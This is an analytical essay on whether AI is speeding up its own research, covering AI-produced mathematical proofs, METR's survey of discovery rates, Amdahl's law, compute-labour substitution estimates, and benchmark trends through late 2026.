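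Yet models of the same generation failed when Epoch AI asked them to match one recent training method. OpenAI and Anthropic may have used stronger models for mathematics than the ones Epoch AI tested, but that can't fully explain the difference. Alpöge had already used a Claude Fable model to refute the Jacobian conjecture, one of 18 problems that the mathematician Stephen Smale chose in 1998 for the next century. In Epoch AI's test, the training method that Claude Fable 5 produced gave no improvement.

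### Succeeding 9% of the time

OpenAI's release of 6 October shows how AI can produce mathematical results in bulk. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published 722 papers on the 372 (about 9%) that the model solved or made progress on. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

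Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this costs $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, OpenAI spent between $1,100 and $11,000 per success, which is very little for a problem that experts had worked on for years.

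The most famous results took more effort. OpenAI didn't use its standard procedure for the October release's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts at the full proof, according to a Quanta report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

A model that fails nine times in ten is useful only if someone can pick out its successes. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, makes this possible even when nobody understands the argument. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean, and written versions were more than 250,000 pages long. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked it within a day. Dozens of people ran the code without errors. Two tools confirmed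 that it proved the hypothesis exactly as experts had already stated it in Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics. Several independently written programs then checked the proof itself.

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture also has a Lean certificate. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, told Aaronson that it read like the work of someone on psychedelics. Fewer than half of the October results had a complete certificate when they came out, so people still have to check many of the others. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

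The success rate partly explains the puzzle. Only the 372 successes, out of roughly 4,000 problems, made the news. Epoch AI instead chose a single problem in advance. A model that solves 9% of hard problems will fail on any one of them 91% of the time, so failing to match one training method isn't very surprising. However, the rate depends heavily on the choice of problems, and an earlier OpenAI announcement reported 45%.

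But a proof checker rejects a failed proof, while a useless training method still produces a trained model with a plausible score.

### Testing a proof and testing a training method

| | Mathematical proof | New training method |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost of one test** | Usually low once the proof is in Lean | Hours on several chips for a small model, and far more for a large one |
| **Noise** | None | The same program scores differently each time |
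| **Goal** | Often fixed for decades | Someone has to choose what to measure |
| **Scale** | A general proof covers every case | A gain in a small model may vanish in a large one |
| **Training data** | Almost unlimited attempts with automatic grades | Each grade requires an experiment |

Noise matters because most ideas fail. Suppose a company tests 4,000 changes to its training program, of which 9%, or 360, help. 80% of the good changes pass the test, and 5% of the useless ones pass by luck. The company has 288 good changes and 182 useless ones, and can't tell which are which. If it tests all 470 again, about 230 good changes and 9 useless ones will pass.

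So a researcher who wants to find the truth can manage the noise, since the second round adds only 12% to the number of tests. Most of the compute goes to the first round. A typical run in the human project that Epoch AI used as its yardstick took 24 chip-hours. At that rate, 4,000 tests would take 96,000 chip-hours, or 32 times what Epoch AI gave each agent.

A change that improves small models but not large ones will pass every test on small models, so repeating those tests won't reveal that it fails at scale. Mathematicians don't have this problem, because a proof about all numbers covers the large ones too.

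The supply of training data probably affects how good the models are. A company can have a computer grade millions of attempted proofs and train a model on the results. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* argues that wherever such grading was easy, as in board games, researchers needed relatively little effort to build superhuman AI. Practice at AI research is much slower. Even the small experiments that Falck and colleagues used to train Faraday could take up to an hour each.

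These differences help explain why agents did badly when Epoch AI asked them for a new training method. They explain the speedrun results less well, because speedruns have a fixed goal and a test that takes minutes or seconds. If quick checking were enough, AI should have transformed such contests by now.

### The rate of public discoveries

METR looked for signs of this in an August 2026 survey, *How much has discovery accelerated?* It used AI agents to gather and analyse public records of discoveries in software security, mathematics and optimisation, looking for a change in the rate of discovery around January 2026, when AI's effects might have become visible. METR checked the agents' work but warns that mistakes probably remain.

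The clearest change was in reported vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. The fourth column below compares the annual rate in 2026 with the total for 2025.

| Software | 2025 | 2026 up to METR's count | Rate compared with 2025 | Credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (transfers data) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL (encrypts data) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 46% |
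| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1% |

Many of the new flaws were minor. Of the 36 in cURL, 22 had a low severity rating, but the number of more serious ones also rose, from 2 to 14. By one count, the number of flaws that attackers are known to have used was 10% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number of all reported flaws rose by 45%. Attackers may not have had time to use the newer flaws yet.

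In mathematics, METR found a likely but smaller acceleration. The number of new papers in combinatorics roughly doubled between January and July, though more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. AI had helped solve three of the open problems on five well-known lists that year, one of them the Jacobian conjecture. OpenAI's October release came two months after the survey, so the survey's findings on mathematics now understate the change.

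METR found no clear acceleration in optimisation. It followed seven records:

- the NanoGPT and CIFAR speedruns
- a prize for compressing text
- the chess program Stockfish
- a commercial program called Gurobi, for problems such as scheduling
- the best solutions to a public library of similar problems
- the theoretical speed limit for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers)

Stockfish, for example, was still improving at about the same rate as its average since 2013. METR found this puzzling because another team had reported in January that a simple model with very little computing power had beaten the best known results on all five optimisation problems it tried.

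At least two of the seven records could hardly have shown an acceleration, because Gurobi's newest figure was from 2025 and nobody had won the compression prize since 2023. Two others have changed a lot since August, including the NanoGPT speedrun, where Brunborg's idea cut the record by 83% in October.

The other is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes roughly *n*^ω steps when *n* is very large, and people have been trying to lower the best known upper bound on ω since the 1960s. Improvements after 2010 reduced it by only 0.0024, to about 2.3713. In October OpenAI published an AI proof that lowered it to 2.25, a reduction about 50 times as large. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI published another AI proof in November, showing that ω is exactly 2.25.

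This result fits the comparison between proofs and experiments. METR had listed matrix multiplication under optimisation, but researchers improve ω by proving theorems, and a proof about ever larger matrices doesn't by itself make today's training runs faster. In the NanoGPT speedrun, where progress comes from experiments, a person was credited with the October record.

METR suggests several other explanations for the differences between fields, including spending. In April, Anthropic said it would donate up to $100 million worth of access to its model Mythos Preview for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and no speedrun has attracted nearly that much. If spending is the main cause, optimisation could speed up quickly once someone pays for it.

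Another is secrecy, because the survey covers only public discoveries. AI companies have good reason to hide an efficient training method from competitors, so discoveries inside them could be accelerating without showing up in METR's data. They have disclosed some discoveries. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had made one piece of Gemini's code 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. OpenAI has said that text generation became more than 15% more efficient through a project in which GPT-5.6 Sol ran the training. These examples show that AI helps with optimisation inside the companies, but they are too few to show whether the rate of discovery has changed.

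### The case that AI research will follow mathematics

Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that the progress in mathematics is a preview of what will happen to AI research. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months.

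AI models have solved a Millennium Prize problem, although there is little evidence that they can ask deep questions or open up new fields of mathematics. This limitation matters a great deal in mathematics, because mathematicians solve problems as a means to understanding. An AI company mainly wants to know which recipe trains a better model. On this argument, the ability to work through well-defined problems should be more valuable in AI research than in mathematics.

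Patel also thinks that both fields reward persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring areas. For example, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, since others had already worked out important parts of it. This is easier to say in hindsight, because researchers at the time could have combined many other promising ideas, and only experiments could show which combination would work. Agents also need more than the right idea. Epoch AI found that models that probably knew the method from their training data still couldn't match its results.

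Patel concedes that AI's mathematical progress has leaned towards easily verified work such as finding counterexamples. This concession seems to go too far, because only 21% of the results in the October release were counterexamples. Most were general proofs, which often require a long chain of reasoning.

Cindy Wu raised a more serious objection on X, writing that defining a good measure is most of the work of building advanced AI. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answered that good measures already exist, such as a model's loss on text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

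All of these are objective, but some take many more resources than others. Measuring the loss of a small model takes minutes. To test what a model can work out from old texts, a company has to train that model first, then train another for each new method it wants to compare. OpenAI could make 4,000 attempts at mathematics because each one took few resources and could be judged objectively.

Patel's argument about data is stronger. Jerry Han, a Princeton student, worked with Patel to study public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the gains in data came from better filtering and better artificial examples. That work doesn't require expertise in other subjects, and an agent can compare two filters by training small models on the data each one produces.

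Results in several other parts of AI research are easy to check. An agent can find bugs, tune an optimiser on a small model, or make code faster and confirm that the output hasn't changed. A success rate like the one in mathematics would be very useful here, because a company doesn't need the answer to one particular question. It can try thousands of small changes and keep the ones that help.

The analogy between mathematics and AI research is weakest where a company has to choose what to measure or learn whether a gain will hold in its largest models. More intelligence may help researchers guess better, but they still have to pay for the large run to find out. The shortage of training data is easier to fix, because AI companies can afford far more practice experiments than an outside research team. In mathematics, models went from struggling with high-school competition problems to solving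 famous open problems in about two years.

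## Why does faster work on parts of research speed up the whole by less?

Even if an AI company's agents write code ten times as fast as people, its large training runs can still take just as long. The overall speedup then depends less on how fast the agents are than on how much of the work they don't speed up.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a researcher spends ten days on a project, five writing code and five training a model and interpreting the result. An agent that codes ten times as fast cuts the coding to half a day. The project then takes 5.5 days, which makes it 1.82 times as fast.

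Amdahl's law is the general version of this calculation. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 to show how little a computer gains from extra processors when part of a program can't use them. Let *p* be the share of the original time that went on the work AI speeds up, and *s* the factor by which AI speeds it up. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the untouched work still takes 1 − *p* and the rest now takes *p*/*s*. Dividing the old time by the new gives

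speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

| Share of the work AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.82x | 1.98x | 2x |
| 90% | 5.3x | 9.2x | 10x |
| 99% | 9.2x | 50x | 100x |

If AI helps with only half the work, making that half a hundred times faster instead of ten adds little to the overall speed. Extending the help to 90% of the work adds far more. Agents already code quickly, so making them code even faster speeds up research only a little. Research would speed up more if agents learned to do something new, such as working out why a training run failed.

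The law assumes a fixed list of tasks done one after another, but researchers can change the list. Someone who used to spend two days deciding which of five designs to test can have an agent build all five in an afternoon. That replaces slow work with fast work, so the gain is larger than the law predicts. Kwa's estimate of the uplift at Anthropic relies on this kind of shift. But testing five designs means training five models, so the researcher saves time by using more chips.

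### More researchers on the same chips

A company can copy an AI researcher as often as it likes, but each copy needs chips to run on and more chips to test its ideas. Chips running these copies can't train models at the same time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. It also quotes OpenAI's statement from July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

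The σ in Kwa's calculation, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, can also describe how well research labour replaces compute. If compute gets 1% cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. A common formula with equal weights for the two inputs is

research output = (½ *L*^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ *C*^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

where *L* and *C* are labour and compute as multiples of their present amounts. (At σ = 1, output is the square root of *L* × *C*.) If compute stays the same, extra labour has these effects:

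| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 1x | 1x |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 10x | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3x | 30x | no limit |

At σ = 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law with half the work sped up. The results for σ = 0.5 and σ = 2 differ by a factor of 2.4 with ten times the labour, and by a factor of 15 with a hundred times the labour. People who disagree about σ can therefore roughly agree about AI research today but disagree greatly about a future with millions of AI researchers.

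### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how AI companies' mix of compute and staff changed as prices changed. They collected figures on staff, wages, chip prices and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when people still did nearly all the research.

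When Whitfill and Wu counted compute as the number of calculations a company could do, σ came out at 2.58. On that estimate, enough AI labour could largely make up for a shortage of chips. But the largest models had grown enormously over the decade, so the same number of calculations was enough for fewer and fewer full-size experiments. When they instead counted the number of near-full-size experiments a company could run, σ came out at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

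The estimates differ because compute got much cheaper when measured per calculation but more expensive when measured per full-size experiment. Over the period, the companies spent a shrinking share of their money on wages and a growing share on compute. By the first measure, they were moving money to the input that was getting cheaper, as they would if compute could replace labor. By the second, they were spending a growing share on something whose price was rising, as they would if they couldn't manage without it.

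Whitfill and Wu don't say which estimate to believe. Allowing for the size of the largest models completely changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if calculations were the right measure. But the data behind the second estimate are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This keeps the number of full-size experiments constant, when it is one of the two things whose changes they wanted to study. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. They also had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

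### Improvements that get harder to find

Even with plenty of chips, researchers may run out of easy improvements. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a 2025 essay by Ho and Whitfill for Epoch AI, describes this with a number called the returns to R&D, or *r*. If doubling research effort doubles how efficiently software uses training compute, *r* is 1. If it quadruples the efficiency, *r* is 2.

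Once AI does all the research, the pace of progress depends heavily on whether *r* is above or below 1. Suppose a company doubles its software's efficiency, so it can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If *r* is 0.5, the extra researchers multiply efficiency by 1.41, the next round multiplies it by 1.19, and the one after that by 1.09. All the rounds after the first doubling together amount to just one more doubling. If *r* is 2, the factors are 4, 16 and 256.

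Ho and Whitfill first estimated *r* using the number of published papers as a measure of research effort. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models were all above 1, with very wide margins of error. They then estimated *r* for OpenAI, where compute was growing about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. If compute is given a weight of two thirds, its rough share of spending, research effort grew 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, so their estimate of *r* was just under 1.

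These estimates come from years when compute and staff were growing together. If only the number of AI researchers grows and σ is 1, *r* falls to a third of its value, because labour has only a third of the weight. That puts all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1. With a higher σ, *r* would fall by less. If σ is below 1, the shortage of compute eventually stops the loop, however high *r* is.

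Ho and Whitfill think the data are too poor to settle the question. Papers about language leave out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a part of the transformer that came largely from computer vision. OpenAI's figures leave out the academics whose work the company uses. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would raise *r*. No one has a good yearly record of software efficiency either, only an average growth rate.

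The formula may also be wrong. Economists devised it for whole economies that grow by a few percent a year. It has no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it predicts that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes, even though they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

Ho and Whitfill therefore want experiments. A company could give its researchers compute budgets of randomly chosen sizes and compare their progress. It could also test whether methods that work on small models still work on larger ones, though only a few companies could afford full-size tests. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions. The experiments could use AI agents instead of human researchers, or companies could ask their research managers how much faster research would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. The answers would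 be guesses, but comparing them would give at least a rough idea of σ.

### When a feedback loop sustains itself

Whitfill and Cunningham presented the paper by Cunningham and colleagues in a July 2026 note for METR. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any feedback and others only for full automation. They ask instead when acceleration would be self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up even if the company developing the AI gets no more staff or chips.

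In their basic model, research improves the efficiency of the algorithms, which affects later research in two ways. It changes how hard the next improvement is to find, and it makes the AI models more capable, so they help more with the research. The paper measures each effect as an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. (This is different from the elasticity of substitution.) Acceleration is self-sustaining if

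effect of past improvements on new ones + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on new improvements) > 1

The threshold is 1 because growth is a percentage. When the algorithms are 1% more efficient, researchers have to find 1% more improvement per year to keep the growth rate steady, and more than that to speed it up. In industries from farming to computer chips, the effect of past improvements is well below 1 by itself, so the loop through AI capability has to make up the difference for growth to speed up.

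To put numbers on this, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition as three factors whose product must be greater than 1:

- **Return to research.** They assume that efficiency and research effort both tripled each year, which gives a return of 1.
- **Capability gained from efficiency.** They use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which doubling a model's effective compute adds about 4.5 points. In the units of the formula, this is 6.5.
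- **Research effort gained from capability.** This is the unknown. It has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point has to increase research effort by about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave no uplift at the start of that period and 4x at the end, the figure that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview. That is growth of about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, research effort would have had to grow roughly tenfold over those 16 points.

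The 9% figure is probably too high. Staff may have overestimated their uplift, and the calculation counts a 4x uplift for people as four times the research effort, even though compute didn't also quadruple. Greenblatt's formula, which raises labour to the power of 0.55, gives about 5% per point.

But the threshold may also be too high. Cunningham and colleagues list a newer estimate that efficiency is growing tenfold a year. If that is right and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, which the loop would meet with the 9% figure but not the 5% one. Averaging over 16 points also hides any recent rise in the gain per point. If the last five points had doubled research effort, each would have added about 14%.

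Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger. Their conclusion seems reasonable, but it is not reassuring because the margin is too small and the inputs are too rough. In their note, Whitfill and Cunningham say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A later paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), found self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations. In its model, AI has to improve both by becoming able to do more research tasks and by doing more work per chip on the tasks it can already do. The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, so the 49% is probably too high if chips are the main bottleneck.

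Progress can be fast without being self-sustaining, for example if a company keeps buying chips. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the two with a "reproduction number", like the one for an epidemic. When the number is above 1, the effect of each improvement grows from one development cycle to the next. The number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, so a forecaster who waits for a visible jump may be late to recognize the change.

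A loop can also sustain itself for a while and then run out, producing what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If half the cost of training comes from a process that AI can't improve, training will still cost half as much as before even if AI makes the other half free, which is Amdahl's law again. Some improvements also have a limit. If a program runs the chips at 50% of their maximum speed, researchers can at most double its speed.

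### Lambert's brakes

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has helped train open language models, thinks AI companies will lose part of the gain at every step. In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 post on his blog Interconnects, he predicts that progress will be closer to linear than exponential.

One limit Lambert describes is that agents are good at raising a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He says that more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training is in getting the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. Useful discoveries can also be unexpected. When Lambert and his colleagues built a model called Tülu 3, they added a small set of examples to teach it to follow instructions, and it also got better at mathematics. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* describes this as a lucky find that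 nobody could have reached by improving one score step by step.

Running more agents also speeds up research by less and less. A researcher can make good use of three or four agents, and some can keep 30 or 40 busy, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of the same model tend to propose the same ideas. Suppose there are 100 ideas worth trying and each agent picks one at random. Ten agents will try about ten different ideas, 100 will try about 63, and 1,000 will try practically all of them. The last tenfold increase in agents adds only 58% more ideas. A coordinator could prevent the duplication, but then 900 of the 1,000 agents would be idle.

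Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, expects designing and testing experiments to become ten times faster, but not forming hypotheses and building intuition. If designing and testing take up 70% of the work and the rest gets no faster, Amdahl's law implies that the whole becomes only 2.7 times faster. He also argues that organisations limit the speedup because people decide who gets the chips. Managers have to choose between rival projects and paying customers, and he doubts that they would hand billions of dollars' worth of compute to agents. He adds that companies may not be able to keep devoting the same share of their compute to research as the total grows, especially if they plan to go public.

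The limit on parallel agents is the most convincing of these explanations, because it applies even when every agent is competent. The organisational explanation is weaker, because managers can change their minds and large gains from agents would give companies a strong reason to give them more chips. OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that at least one company has started to do so. The narrowness of the agents may not last either. In October, Lambert thought it reasonable to expect AI to automate research on model designs and pretraining data selection within two or three years (*I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, 2026). He also expects companies to use up the easy efficiency gains within a few years.

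In a reply to Lambert's earlier post, a reader who thinks a rapid intelligence explosion is likely pointed out that the huge speed-ups in *AI 2027* come only after AI beats people at all of AI research, including the messy work with data. Before that, the reader expected superhuman coding to speed up research only about threefold. The reader and Lambert therefore disagree less about today's bottlenecks than about how soon AI will do the rest of the work. Experts disagree about the timing too. According to Lambert, the AI researcher John Schulman expects AI to make researchers ten times as productive in about two years. Charlie O'Neill, who took part in the same podcast, expects it to take five to ten years, because researchers still have to absorb information and decide which experiment to run next.

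### Doing more with the same chips

If AI learned to do the rest of the work, humans would no longer slow the research, but the shortage of chips still would. People who expect an intelligence explosion have several answers to this argument.

Better ideas reduce the compute needed for each improvement. If one experiment in twenty leads to an improvement, and better judgement raises this to one in ten, the company finds twice as many improvements with the same chips. An agent can also stop a hopeless run early or find a bug before the run starts. A high σ means that labour can replace compute in these ways. This requires good judgement, which was the agents' weakest point in the open-ended projects.

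More efficient algorithms help less than they seem to, because they improve the main training run as well as the experiments. Whitfill and Wu note that the number of full-size experiments a company can run depends on the ratio of its research compute to its training compute, and this ratio stays the same when both become more efficient.

Small experiments are a more promising way to save chip time. If researchers can reliably predict the result of a full-size run from one a thousandth the size, they can run a thousand tests in the chip time that a single full-size run would take. Companies already do this, so it would speed up progress further only if AI made the predictions better or the tests even smaller.

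Some good ideas fail small-scale tests. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with made-up numbers. A mixture of experts, a model that uses only some of its weights for each token, might make a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. An agent with a small budget could easily mistake the small gain for chance and drop the idea. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with Davidson and James Tillman, names the transformer as another breakthrough that helps only at large scale.

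Such ideas also distort the record of past progress, because some of the gains that people credit to better algorithms appeared only as companies bought more chips. With a fixed number of chips, progress would be slower than the recorded rate. Davidson thinks the distortion is small, since companies probably measure their algorithms every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. But he is guessing how companies measure, and they haven't published the data needed to check.

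Companies also work to relieve bottlenecks. When researchers become faster, each extra chip is worth more to the company because there are more good ideas to test on it. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour alone makes research about 1.5 times as fast, while doubling research compute as well makes it twice as fast. Better models can help pay for those chips by bringing in revenue and investors. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity is growing 3.3 times a year.

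Adding compute doesn't remove the bottleneck immediately, because data centres take time to build and opponents can block them. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Adding compute also makes AI's own contribution harder to isolate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, calculates that if Anthropic increased its research compute in step with its researchers' uplift, AI would account for less than half of the company's acceleration.

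So far the shortage of chips doesn't seem to have stopped the acceleration at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would keep progress there from speeding up further over the next year. That is evidence against a very low σ, but only for a company that keeps getting more chips. It doesn't show what would happen if the number of AI researchers grew a hundredfold while the number of chips stayed the same.

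## Has AI progress itself become faster?

If AI systems are speeding up their own improvement, models should be improving more per year than they used to, so the final test is the pace of progress.

It is also a slow test. Suppose that in January an agent helps someone find a better way to filter training data. The team tries it on small models until March, then uses it in a large training run that ends in July. Reinforcement learning and safety tests take until September, and outside groups publish the new model's scores in October. METR calls this kind of evidence "intrinsically a lagging metric". Public scores at the end of 2026 therefore mostly reflect research people did in the first half of the year with the agents they had then.

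AI companies can see progress a little earlier than the public because they have access to their own unreleased models. In December, Anthropic published results for three such models. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the newest of them, from November, is well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2.

### The capability index in November

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) lets researchers compare models years apart, even though the old models fail today's tests and the new ones find the old tests trivial. The formula behind a similar index that Epoch AI built for mathematics shows how this can work:

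chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model succeeds 50% of the time when its ability equals the difficulty, 73% when its ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best match all the results. The units have no natural meaning, so Epoch AI set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

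From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the best score among ordinary models rose by 6 points a year. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since then.

Extending that line to mid-November 2026 gives a record of about 168, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174.1 for the next record-setting model. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it. A score of 174 is six points above the line, or about five months ahead of the trend.

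This is at the very top of the range, so it suggests an acceleration but doesn't establish one. Records also come in bursts, and in mid-August the best score was still the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 set in June, two points below the line. Two companies reached 174 within weeks of each other, which makes a fluke less likely, but both scores come from the same benchmarks and may share the same errors.

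The width of the range adds to the delay. If the pace doubled tomorrow from 14 to 28 points a year, the record would take about five months to get six points above the old line, not counting the time the improvements take to reach a finished model.

Time horizons have also grown faster since 2024, but how much faster depends on the tasks used to measure them. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. For the same models, time horizons since 2024 doubled every 109 days (tenfold a year) on the old tasks and every 89 days (seventeenfold a year) on the new ones.

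### Comparing curves on data they haven't seen

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) describes a more careful test for acceleration than looking at a rising graph, where it is easy to imagine a bend. The test covers four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), the mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

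Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. One was a straight line, which represents steady progress. Another used separate straight lines for reasoning models and all other models. The most extreme curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

A curve that can bend will always fit past data at least as well as a straight line, because it can also be straight. So Epoch AI fitted each curve only to data before a cut-off, checked its predictions against later data, then moved the cut-off forward by one data point and repeated the process. For example, suppose the record stood at 120, 123, 126 and 133 in four successive half-years. The best-fitting straight line predicts 136 for the next half-year, and the best-fitting quadratic, a simple curve, predicts 141. If the next score is 136, the line predicted better, even though the curve fitted the earlier scores more closely. Epoch AI mainly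 compared the errors over the six months after each cut-off.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, fitting two separate lines gave the best predictions. Reasoning models brought a sudden jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies haven't focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of problem. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models appeared, so it could have missed a change in pace. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can grade the answers. Progress in research judgement may not have sped up in the same way.

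The test also doesn't show whether progress is still speeding up. Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well as the two lines. This matters because a new training method could raise the pace once and leave it steady, whereas a strong feedback loop would keep raising it.

The acceleration happened too early for AI to have caused much of it. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the change in the ECI to April 2024 and a smaller one in time horizons to October 2024, when coding agents were still very weak. Even in early 2025, AI tools slowed down the experienced programmers in METR's trial. So in the best-documented acceleration of AI progress, the pace roughly doubled with hardly any help from AI.

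### Did Anthropic just catch up?

METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast by October 2026 concerns a later change, when agents were much better. In late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist offered another explanation for it in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of short posts. On this account, the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when they did so by a similar factor. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI.

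Epoch AI's scores roughly fit this account. The rates below come from the first and last model in each period:

| Company | Period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 6 |
| OpenAI | o1 (December 2024) to GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 14 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 14 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 23 |

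If AI assistance were the main cause, we might expect OpenAI to have sped up again in late 2025 too, since its researchers also had good agents. The table shows no such speedup, although a single average could hide a recent change. However, nostalgebraist's explanation doesn't account for why Anthropic's reasoning training would take effect so late, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already a reasoning model in February 2025.

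Model size is another possible cause. In 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models above its Opus line, and Fable 5 belongs to the same class. Among Opus models alone, the rate rose from 13.5 points per year before Opus 4.5 to 17.5 between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5, an increase of about 30%, which is far less than a doubling.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's own version of the index, which includes unreleased models and on which the recent trend is 29 points a year. A large jump with Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also matched the data well. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump plus a moderate acceleration is harder to exclude with so few models.

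### A sharp turn in pretraining

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released in November, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that companies should track how well a model predicts text after pretraining. This is measured by the same loss that contestants try to lower in the NanoGPT speedrun. Unlike benchmark scores, this loss can't hit a ceiling of 100%.

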